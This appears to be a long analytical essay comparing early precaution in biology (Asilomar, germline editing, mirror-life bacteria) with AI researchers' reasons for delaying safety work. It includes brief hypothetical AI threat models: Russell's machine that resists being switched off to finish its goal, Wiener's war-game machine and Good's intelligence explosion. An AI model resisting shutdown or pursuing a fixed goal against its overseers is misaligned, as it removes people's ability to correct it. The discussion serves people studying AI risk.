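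In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but everyone observed it.

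The following February, 155 people, including 21 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the research could resume. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if their experiments hurt anyone, and Berg remembers some of them turning pale. The organisers expected to lose a vote on their proposals and had planned not to hold one. When the biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a show of hands, at most five or six people opposed any part of the proposals. In the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, the virologist David Baltimore and the other organisers describe almost unanimous support for making containment part of every experiment.

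The NIH issued rules based on the proposals in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. The day the NIH issued the rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about a ban on the research that would have affected Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

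### Matching precautions to risk

The organisers did not know how dangerous the experiments were, so they proposed stricter containment for those that seemed riskier. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a category of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
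|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seemed unlikely to be much more harmful than the originals | No drawing up liquids by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; low air pressure indoors, so that air flows in and not out; weakened bacteria |
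| High | Organisms that could cause severe harm | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; bacteria that could not spread outside, as confirmed by rigorous tests |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous microbes; toxin genes; large cultures that could make harmful products | No experiments for the time being |

The weakened bacteria were a second safeguard. Suppose bacteria escape from one experiment in a thousand, and one escaped strain in a thousand can survive outdoors. If the two failures are independent, only one experiment in a million releases a strain that survives.

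The second defence was weaker than scientists thought. To disable a strain, they usually removed a gene it needed to make an essential nutrient, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. But ordinary *E. coli* still make the nutrient. Years later the geneticist George Church and his colleagues found that the disabled bacteria can feed on what spills out when ordinary ones break open.

The organisers expected to make mistakes. They wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more, and they called for research on how well laboratory bacteria survive in nature. This let them begin before they had a good estimate of the danger.

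Grace, however, looked for signs that the conference had prepared for risks at least fifteen years away and found almost none. Baltimore told her that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off because they were busy with what was already possible. He also knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods, so there had been little opportunity to start safety work earlier.

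Bias, sound judgement and incentives could each have led scientists to act when they did. The danger was close, they could name the experiments that worried them, and they feared lawsuits and legislation if they did nothing. But Berg, Singer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. Scientists may have had good reasons for confidence in experiments they knew well. Still, self-interest can explain the difference and distance cannot, because the experiments were all equally close in time.

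Money was a smaller obstacle at the time of Asilomar than it later became. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces commercial interest in gene cloning back to experiments by Mertz and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, but only a few companies took part in the Asilomar discussions. Berg told Grace that Congress later became interested in banning the research, but that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest. He thinks scientists with concerns should ally with the public before companies become involved.

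### Was the alarm excessive?

Watson signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against regulation of any kind. He later said that for a couple of years he "just thought about regulations, not about science". At the end of the conference, he voted against letting the organisers write the final statement on the participants' behalf. Joshua Lederberg also voted against it, as did Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer. Cohen said people who disagreed had been afraid to speak, so the scientists may have agreed less than the vote suggested.

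The critics were right that the experiments were fairly safe. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Precautions cannot explain most of this safety record, because by then the rules no longer covered most recombinant DNA experiments.

It is harder to say whether scientists should have known this in 1975. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, had written to Berg the previous September to argue that bacteria exchange DNA in nature all the time, even in the human gut. If one of the new combinations gave bacteria an advantage, he reasoned, it would already be widespread. Later research confirmed that such exchanges are common, but in 1975 this was unproven, and few of the scientists at Asilomar were experts in infectious disease.

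Berg conceded he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but thought caution had been sensible because they "had no data as a basis for deciding". Most of his committee privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but none could rule it out. Even a small chance of a cancer epidemic could justify the pause, which delayed the most restricted experiments by about two years.

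The rules also improved general laboratory safety. Many biochemists had moved into the field without learning to handle microbes. Berg recalled that experts in dangerous bacteria were horrified to see students pour gallons of live culture down the sink. The rules forced scientists to learn safer methods, which also protected them from natural diseases. This also counts against premise 3, that early work will not carry over, because some of it was useful even though the hazard it was meant for did not exist.

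Nobody knows whether the precautions would have been enough against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and safety measures that halve the chance of escape. The measures would prevent half the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape could destroy civilisation.

### What Asilomar left out

At the opening session, Baltimore announced that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or military uses of the new techniques. According to a history by Sheldon Krimsky that Grace quotes, Baltimore excluded genetic engineering because it was full of questions about values and politics that would get in the way of the technical discussion. Forty years later, Baltimore told Grace that the scientists knew about these questions but felt unqualified to answer them for everyone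 else.

Berg and Singer gave a different explanation in 1995, writing that the omission was deliberate, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". In 2004 Berg again described the applications as far in the future, and said the organisers had accepted that they would deal with other issues as these became "imminent and estimable".

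The evidence from the conference itself therefore supports divisiveness more directly than distance as the reason for putting off discussion of human genetic engineering. The clearest statements about distance came decades later, when Berg and Singer were answering critics. But they may not have invented that reason afterwards, since Singer had already said in 1978 that predicting when particular scientific advances would come was "a foolish exercise" and that making policy for them was premature. The subject was both contentious and remote, and there is no good way to tell which reason would have been enough on its own.

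Distance is a weaker explanation for why the conference excluded weapons. One of its working groups wrote that military uses perhaps had the greatest potential for harm, and urged governments to ban them by treaty. Many scientists suspected that the Soviet Union was already working on such weapons. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and were not the right people to worry about it. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US arms-control agency to ask whether the existing treaty on biological weapons covered the new techniques. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer weapons.

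People could have done useful work on human genetic engineering in 1975. Richard Roblin, one of the organisers, had already published proposals in *Science* for the responsible use of gene therapy. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who had corresponded with Berg after a dinner at Singer's home in 1970, favoured allowing genetic changes only to treat disease. He asked how anyone could enforce that limit, and what people owed to future generations who would inherit the changes. These questions did not depend on which technique scientists would eventually use.

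### Editing human embryos

In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could direct a bacterial enzyme, Cas9, to cut DNA at a place they chose. The method, known as CRISPR, soon made it much easier to change genes in human cells. Unlike a change to a patient's blood cells, a change to the germline (sperm, eggs or very early embryos) can pass to descendants.

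Baltimore joined a small meeting about the technique in Napa, California, in January 2015. In an interview with Caltech, he said the possibility of germline changes in people concerned him most. That spring he was the lead author of a letter in *Science* that urged restraint, which Berg and Doudna also signed. Hurlbut (2015) describes it in *Limits of Responsibility* as a call for a worldwide moratorium on genetic changes that future generations would inherit.

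Baltimore also led the organisation of an international summit that December, where he said "the unthinkable has become conceivable", as Caltech Magazine's *Threading the Needle* reports. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. They supported continued laboratory research and did not ask for a permanent ban.

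In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but doctors already had reliable ways to prevent a father from passing it to his child. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because the edits had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and because nobody knew what other effects the edits might have. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

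If Berg and his colleagues had put off the issue for good reasons, they should have returned to it once it met the conditions Berg described. They largely did. Baltimore and Berg both called for restraint after CRISPR had made germline editing practical and more than three years before He's announcement. But the case counts against premise 4, that there would be time later, because three years was too short to settle a dispute about values and turn the answer into rules that every country would enforce.

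Starting in 1975 might not have prevented He's experiment either. China already had guidelines against using genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy, and he went ahead without telling the authorities. The Asilomar rules worked partly because most American researchers in the field depended on NIH money and the people who agreed to the rules were the ones doing the experiments. By 2018, CRISPR was cheap and fertility clinics worldwide could create embryos.

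The disagreement about values also persisted after the technique arrived. In Caltech's *Lessons on Human Genome Editing*, Baltimore predicts that there will eventually be a moral argument for using germline editing against conditions such as Huntington's disease. Starting earlier would have allowed more time for this debate but might not have ended it.

In the 1970s the NIH created an advisory committee to oversee the hazards of laboratory experiments with recombinant DNA, and this committee did prove useful for some of what Asilomar had left out. As worries about those hazards faded, it turned to gene therapy, which was its main work by 2015.

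### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and could not reverse so many molecules at once. But scientists might eventually build one from mirror-image parts, or gradually convert an ordinary bacterium.

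In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They explained that immune systems recognise microbes largely through molecules that fit together by shape, as a glove fits only one hand. Normally the body's cells cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces, which helps trigger antibody production. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

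Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small gaps in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply instead. They might not need to adapt to their host, so they could infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to consume them. If mirror bacteria spread through soil and water, people and crops could face repeated infection.

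Mirror bacteria would have one clear disadvantage, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that *E. coli* can grow well on these alone. Scientists could also give mirror bacteria the ability to digest ordinary glucose. The argument remains uncertain because most of the evidence comes from separate molecules and ordinary bacteria, and nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one.

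The group included people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most members were sceptical of the danger at first. In an article for Think Global Health, two members estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and also a member, was less sure. "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" he says in *The story of mirror life* (2025), which reports estimates of 10 to 50 years.

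Adamala and colleagues rejected the Asilomar approach of matching containment to risk. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and anyone who obtained them could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror-image antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The group therefore recommended that no one try to make mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work.

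They also wanted to block two earlier steps, making a complete mirror-image genome and making a full set of mirror-image proteins. They suggested considering checks on purchases of the building blocks for mirror-image DNA. But they recommended no new restrictions on making individual mirror-image molecules for other purposes. Some of these molecules could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

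### The dispute over limits

Supporters and critics of the warning discussed it at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year John Glass, a synthetic biologist who co-wrote the *Science* paper, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes him but reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions by June 2026.

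Most of the disagreement is about which earlier steps to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on mirror-image molecules. He distinguished this research from creating a living mirror organism, which he thinks is far off. If he is right, restricting it now could hold back useful medicines while doing little to prevent a danger that may never arise.

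Mirror-image ribosomes are a particularly difficult case. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and mirror-image versions could make mirror-image drugs far more easily than chemists can. They would also be a major step towards a mirror cell, since any such cell would need them. The *Science* paper did not single them out. Restricting them would give more warning before anyone could build a mirror bacterium, but would also prevent more of the useful research.

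The objection that it is too soon is stronger against broad limits than against a ban on the final step, making mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues see little benefit in the bacteria because chemists can make the same drugs in other ways. Banning only the bacteria would therefore sacrifice very little, and would be worthwhile even if the probability of disaster were low. Governments could lift the ban if later research was reassuring, but nobody could recall the bacteria after they had spread. A ban on mirror-image ribosomes would sacrifice more and therefore needs better evidence.

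Official bodies have moved slowly. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, draws on a recent US National Academies report about cells built from separate parts. She argues that current safety rules often depend on an organism's category or DNA sequences, and that regulators should pay more attention to what a system can do and how people will use it. This matters for mirror bacteria because a list of known dangerous organisms would not include something that does not exist yet.

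In November 2026 the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), an introduction for policymakers who might be new to the subject. The guide repeats the estimate of 10 to 30 years and covers policy discussions that are still taking shape. Almost two years after the warning, governments had not agreed on a common set of rules. Agreeing on international limits may take up much of the available time, which is a reason to start early.

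### Why biologists acted early on mirror life

The warning shows that scientists can take a danger seriously when it is decades away, which Asilomar does not. Grace found that Asilomar resembled AI safety work in several ways, including the novelty of the danger and the difficulty of learning from mistakes. But nobody there had prepared for a distant hazard, and she thought that was the most important feature for her comparison with AI.

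One difference was that biologists could describe how mirror bacteria might cause harm without knowing how anyone would build them. Premise 2 of the case for waiting, that the dangerous system will differ from today's, was true, since no mirror cell existed. But the molecules would have the same reversed shape in any design, and scientists could already study how that shape affects the immune system, so the danger was, in Berg's terms, estimable before it was imminent.

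Understanding how a harm would come about is not enough to prevent it. Arrhenius understood in 1896 how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but preventing the warming would have meant changing how millions of people burned coal. Creating a mirror bacterium, by contrast, would take large investments and several major technical advances. A few funders could do much to stop it by withholding money, and a ban could target particular components, such as a full mirror-image genome.

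There was also little money at stake. No company depended on mirror bacteria the way the Ethyl Corporation depended on leaded petrol. Some of the researchers had to give up a scientific ambition, which makes their change of mind more persuasive, but they could continue related research on ordinary synthetic cells.

These three features occurred together, so a single case cannot show which mattered most. Timing also still mattered. Adamala and colleagues note that other scientists had raised the dangers before, and that a thorough analysis became more necessary as the technology advanced. The warning may have come early relative to the hazard, even though it was late relative to the first concerns. Most researchers have also had to give up fairly little so far to heed it. Scientists would find it harder to hold back if a mirror-image ribosome were nearly finished and a drug company wanted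 to buy it.

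## What AI researchers said about waiting

People were warning about losing control of intelligent machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes Turing's conclusion that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

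According to *Mocking AI Panic*, Turing called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote" in a radio talk that year, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years. He proposed no work on the problem.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied control and feedback in machines and animals, gave a warning that did not depend on when the machines he described would be built. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they must be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. For example, a machine trained to win war games on points might do so and destroy the country it was meant to defend.

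Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in *Science* a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and does only what people have put into it. Samuel denied the danger rather than arguing that it could wait, and he missed Wiener's point, because Wiener was worried about machines that do exactly what people have put into them.

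The statistician Irving John Good, who had broken German codes with Turing, expected the danger much sooner. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

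I. J. Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, so a long timeline can't explain why he didn't devote his life's work to making it docile. He thought humanity needed the machine to survive, so he was more concerned about getting it soon than about its docility.

### The 2009 panel

In 2009 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought together a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met at Asilomar to deliberately imitate the geneticists. The panel's interim report described general scepticism about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. It still recommended more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems, and suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable.

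The geneticists had met because they could already do the experiments that worried them, whereas the AI researchers had no comparable experiments and were partly responding to public alarm. They also had a professional reason to avoid bold forecasts. Funding for AI had collapsed twice, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, after researchers promised more than they could deliver. Anyone who talked about superhuman machines risked sounding like the people who had made those promises.

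Most of the panel seem to have thought the danger unlikely, which is different from putting off work on it. Their recommendation shows that even sceptics could name useful work. This is weak evidence against premise 3 of the case for waiting, that early work will not carry over.

### Russell's essay

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, began warning publicly about advanced AI in 2014. *Mocking AI Panic* recounts that he joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in a statement that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. They compared AI researchers to people who hear from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and reply that they will leave the lights on.

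That November Russell made a more technical argument in an essay for the website Edge. If a machine maximises an objective that leaves out something people care about, it will often push that thing to an extreme. A system told only to shorten a hospital's waiting list, for instance, might turn away the patients who take longest to treat. Russell thought engineers would have to solve this problem even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. If he was right, the work would be useful well before superhuman AI arrived, and researchers could do it without knowing how such a machine would be built.

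Russell also criticized confident predictions about dates. His example was Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. This is a good reason to distrust an expert who calls something impossible, but a weaker reason to expect no time to prepare, because the bomb took another twelve years.

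### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument for waiting came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought there might be killer robots in the distant future, but he saw no realistic path to them from the systems he and his colleagues were building.

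The strongest version of this argument is about what anyone can usefully do. Nobody had set foot on Mars, so a planner who tried to limit a Mars colony's population would know nothing about its government, food supply or birth rate. Ng said he could not work "productively" on the problem, which is premise 3. He also relied on premise 1, that the hazard is far off, and premise 5, that present problems deserve the effort more. He thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the job losses AI would soon cause.

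Russell replied in 2019 that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies were spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a project to send the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is a strong reply to premise 1, because the technology's arrival date depends partly on the researchers forecasting it. It is a weaker reply to premise 3, because people planning a trip to Mars know they will need oxygen, but in 2015 it was much less clear what a safe superhuman machine would need.

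The first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, published in 2016, took a similar position. A panel of academics and industry researchers looked at how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine that sustained long-term goals of its own and nobody was likely to soon. They worried that unfounded fear would lead to rules that held back useful systems, and they wanted more attention given to issues such as privacy and fairness.

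This was a reasonable way to advise a city about the next fourteen years. But judging a threat by whether it is "imminent" ignores lead time, since a threat twenty years away may need twenty years of preparation. The study's summary also said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found this astonishing from a field that had been trying to build them. He compared it to leading cancer researchers announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

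### Jet airliners in 1925

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, has argued for waiting on engineering grounds. He has compared regulating superhuman AI now to trying in 1925 to regulate transatlantic flights at near the speed of sound. He developed the comparison in May 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, after a departing OpenAI researcher had called for urgent work on controlling machines much smarter than people.

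LeCun argued that nobody could have made long-distance jets safe before the invention of the jet engine. People can now fly halfway around the world safely because engineers spent decades refining real aircraft, without any special recipe for safety. He wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before working out how to control superhuman AI. This argument assumes that the dangerous system will differ from today's (premise 2), that work done now would not apply to it (premise 3), and that there will be time later (premise 4).

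The history of aviation supports his point about engineering. Nobody in 1925 could have tested a jet's cabin for metal fatigue, which destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954. But governments had already begun to regulate flying. An international convention of 1919 required certificates of airworthiness, and the United States began licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft under a 1926 law. These rules did not mention jets, but they created inspectors and habits of investigation that were useful when jets arrived.

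The comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from accidents. The Comet crashes killed everyone on board, but investigators recovered the wreckage and manufacturers changed their designs. Neither could have happened if the first crash had also disabled the investigators.

In a public online discussion in 2019, LeCun said that engineers would build in safeguards and would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine a goal without them. Russell answered that a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee when it's off. If Russell is right, one kind of failure is predictable for any capable machine with a fixed goal, whatever its design. LeCun would reply that no one needs to build machines that way, and that the details of the design will determine how hard the failure is to prevent.

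### Bengio's reasons

In 2023 some of the field's most famous researchers changed their minds about the dangers of AI and tried to explain their earlier views. Bengio gave the fullest account in an essay that August. He had known for years about the argument that AI could be dangerous, and he listed several reasons why it had made little difference to his work.

One researcher found it hard to feel threatened by the systems in his laboratory because they were so incompetent. Their weakness was fair evidence that dangerous AI was not about to arrive, but it was not evidence about how dangerous a capable system would be. If feeling safe also made him less concerned about later systems, that was a bias.

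He also expected society to get many benefits from AI well before it became dangerous. This is plausible, since people have used AI in medicine and science for years. It supports continuing to build AI for a while, but it doesn't show that safety work should wait, because people can prepare for the later danger while enjoying the early benefits.

Bengio's third reason almost exactly matches premises 2 and 3. Human-level AI seemed so far away that he and his colleagues imagined it would be quite different from current methods, so they thought it would be difficult to design safety mechanisms for it. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because he inferred only from the distance that the design would be different. He now thinks it likely that GPT-4, the OpenAI model that impressed him in 2023, used no fundamentally new principles, and that most of the improvement came from more computing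 power and more or better training.

He also writes that he was glad some other people studied AI safety. He can't have thought their work was entirely useless, so premise 3 does not fully explain why he left it to them. He may have thought he was better suited to his own research on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. That division of labour could be sensible, but only if enough people choose to work on safety.

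The fourth reason is harder to classify. Bengio read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019 and understood the argument, but says he had not "fully digested" what it meant for him emotionally. He connects this with his career, because accepting the argument would have meant questioning the value of his own work. He thinks people in that position tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. Distance would be the explanation under construal level theory, but the experiments give it little support.

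Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence partly by whether one likes the conclusion. It resembles a bias because it distorts the researcher's thinking, and an incentive because the researcher stands to lose something, in this case a good opinion of himself rather than a salary. It doesn't require any belief about when the technology will arrive, but a long timeline gives the researcher a respectable argument for waiting. Yoshua Bengio said in an interview with Obsolete, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, that he and many others "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable".

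When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he eventually cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable.

This sequence fits more than one explanation. His concern rose when the date moved closer, as the bias explanation predicts. But ChatGPT also gave him information about the design of the dangerous system, and someone who had been waiting for good reasons would have acted on that too. Unchanged incentives can't explain why he changed course. He has since redirected his career, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer kinds of AI. He risked less by doing this than a doctoral student with the same views would have,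 because he was already one of the most cited scientists in the world.

### Arguments in the Montreal laboratory

David Krueger, one of Bengio's students, had been making the argument in the same laboratory for about a decade. In late 2012 he took Hinton's online course on neural networks and cut his estimate for human-level AI from at least a century to a couple of decades. He decided to join a leading research group, partly because he was worried about human extinction. He acted on the shorter timeline, as someone who had been postponing the problem should, even though human-level AI still seemed about twenty years away.

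Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013 expecting that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He found that most hadn't thought about it. When he told colleagues over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

The subject became harder to avoid after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Krueger recalls that Bengio went on the radio to play down the danger, saying people were reading too much science fiction. Bengio also told him that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. An email discussion in the laboratory drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

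Krueger has published one of his own emails from the discussion. In it he argued that the immediate rewards of more powerful AI would outweigh the long-term risks for many countries, companies and individuals, and that political change might matter even more than research. He gave this explanation, based on incentives, years before any of the famous researchers changed their minds.

Bengio told Obsolete that he "didn't really pay too much attention" to Krueger's concerns because the danger seemed so far away, but the eleven emails suggest that he paid them a fair amount of attention. The remark about whales was also an argument that there was no danger at all, near or distant. Bengio may have held both views, as people often do when they have several reasons to reject a conclusion. Krueger's memory could also be selective, since he had been on the losing side of the argument and later events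 made him look right.

### Four more explanations

Rob Bensinger was puzzled that many researchers gave substantial odds to a catastrophe in surveys but seemed fairly relaxed about it. He offers four explanations for their inaction. He thinks few were confident that things would go well. Most seemed to assume that they could carry on as normal until there was overwhelming evidence that they couldn't.

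The first explanation is that researchers confused cautious predictions with cautious decisions, as Szilard thought Fermi had. Planning only for modest effects is risky even when the forecast sounds sober, just as it is risky to design a bridge only for light traffic.

He also thinks researchers were waiting for a "fire alarm", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI since the early 2000s. When smoke comes under a door, people often sit still because nobody else has moved. An alarm helps by making it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would have no such signal, because every sign would be open to dispute. The explanation is mostly about incentives, since the first person to react risks looking foolish.

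Third, Bensinger argues that because earlier programs such as the Go-playing AlphaGo had not been dangerous, researchers assumed that later ones would not be either. Bengio remembers a nearly opposite assumption, that future AI would be so different from earlier programs that nobody could prepare for it. The two assumptions are compatible if the new system works differently but is no more dangerous. But someone who switches between them whenever one becomes inconvenient is probably rationalising.

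The fourth explanation is that extinction is so abstract that people think about it in far mode. It has the weakest experimental support.

One critic of Bensinger's account replied that most machine-learning researchers don't really have a probability of extinction in mind. They distrust long theoretical arguments without direct evidence, so they never seriously consider the outcome. The probabilities they give in surveys are then a poor guide to what they believe. If so, the main disagreement is about what counts as evidence, and better arguments about dates would not settle it.

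### "Technically sweet"

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that his tentative estimate by then was 5 to 20 years.

Hinton had also justified his work in a way that did not depend on the technology being far away. When people asked why he worked on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. Hinton told the *Times* that he no longer says this.

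A reporter for *The New Yorker* had heard Hinton say something similar at a meeting in London in 2015. He said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless" about the result, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked him why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

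This explanation has little to do with how far off the danger is. Oppenheimer's colleagues built the bomb in a few years and knew roughly when it would be ready. Researchers enjoy working on a fascinating problem now, while the harm comes later and falls mostly on other people. Present bias would make that enjoyment more tempting, but someone without the bias who cared much more about discovery than about strangers would make the same choice. Shorter timelines may make the work more attractive, because the discovery is closer.

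Hinton has also mentioned a more ordinary excuse. Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes him as consoling himself that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This may well be true of neural networks, which several groups were developing, so one person's restraint might achieve little. But it doesn't explain why that person would not also work on safety, where far fewer people could take their place.

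Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 suggests that employers also influence how freely researchers discuss the dangers of AI. He said that Google had acted responsibly, but he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how his words would affect the company. He was 75 and could easily afford to leave.

### How far to trust these accounts

People who have changed their minds do not reliably remember what they thought before. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross asked students to rate their study skills before and after a course that did not noticeably improve their grades. Afterwards, students who had taken the course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. They expected to have improved, and adjusted their memories to fit. A researcher who now sees AI as an emergency could similarly remember being more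 complacent than they were.

Hinton may be an example. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he and his peers had assumed throughout his career that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. But in 2015 he had called himself hopeless about the outcome and told the *New Yorker* reporter that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He made almost the same point in Toronto. In 2026 he may have been describing the general mood of the field, or his views may have varied over the years. But anyone who had only the 2026 statement about his career would conclude that he had never seen the problem.

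Statements made at the time don't rely on memory, but they can be unreliable in other ways. Ng was speaking to an audience that wanted to hear about new technology, and LeCun was answering a critic of the industry that employed him. People arguing in public also tend to give whichever reason sounds best, which may not be the one that persuaded them.

The sample is biased as well. A famous scientist who regrets his life's work is much more newsworthy than one whose views haven't changed since 2015. Bengio guessed in the interview with Obsolete that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to extinction risk had risen from about 0.1% to 5%. If that was roughly right, his experience in 2023 was very unusual. Surveys give a better idea of what other researchers thought.

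The most useful parts of these accounts are probably the ones that embarrass the speaker. Bengio's admission that he looked the other way does not flatter him, and Hinton's remark about discovery was an unflattering defence in 2015. But confessions may also be meant to persuade. By 2023 both men were trying to get colleagues to change course, and a story about overcoming one's own resistance is a good way to do that.

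### Researchers who did not change their minds

LeCun saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio but drew a different conclusion. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he completely disagreed that machines would dominate people "simply because they are smarter". He thought intelligent machines would bring a new renaissance.

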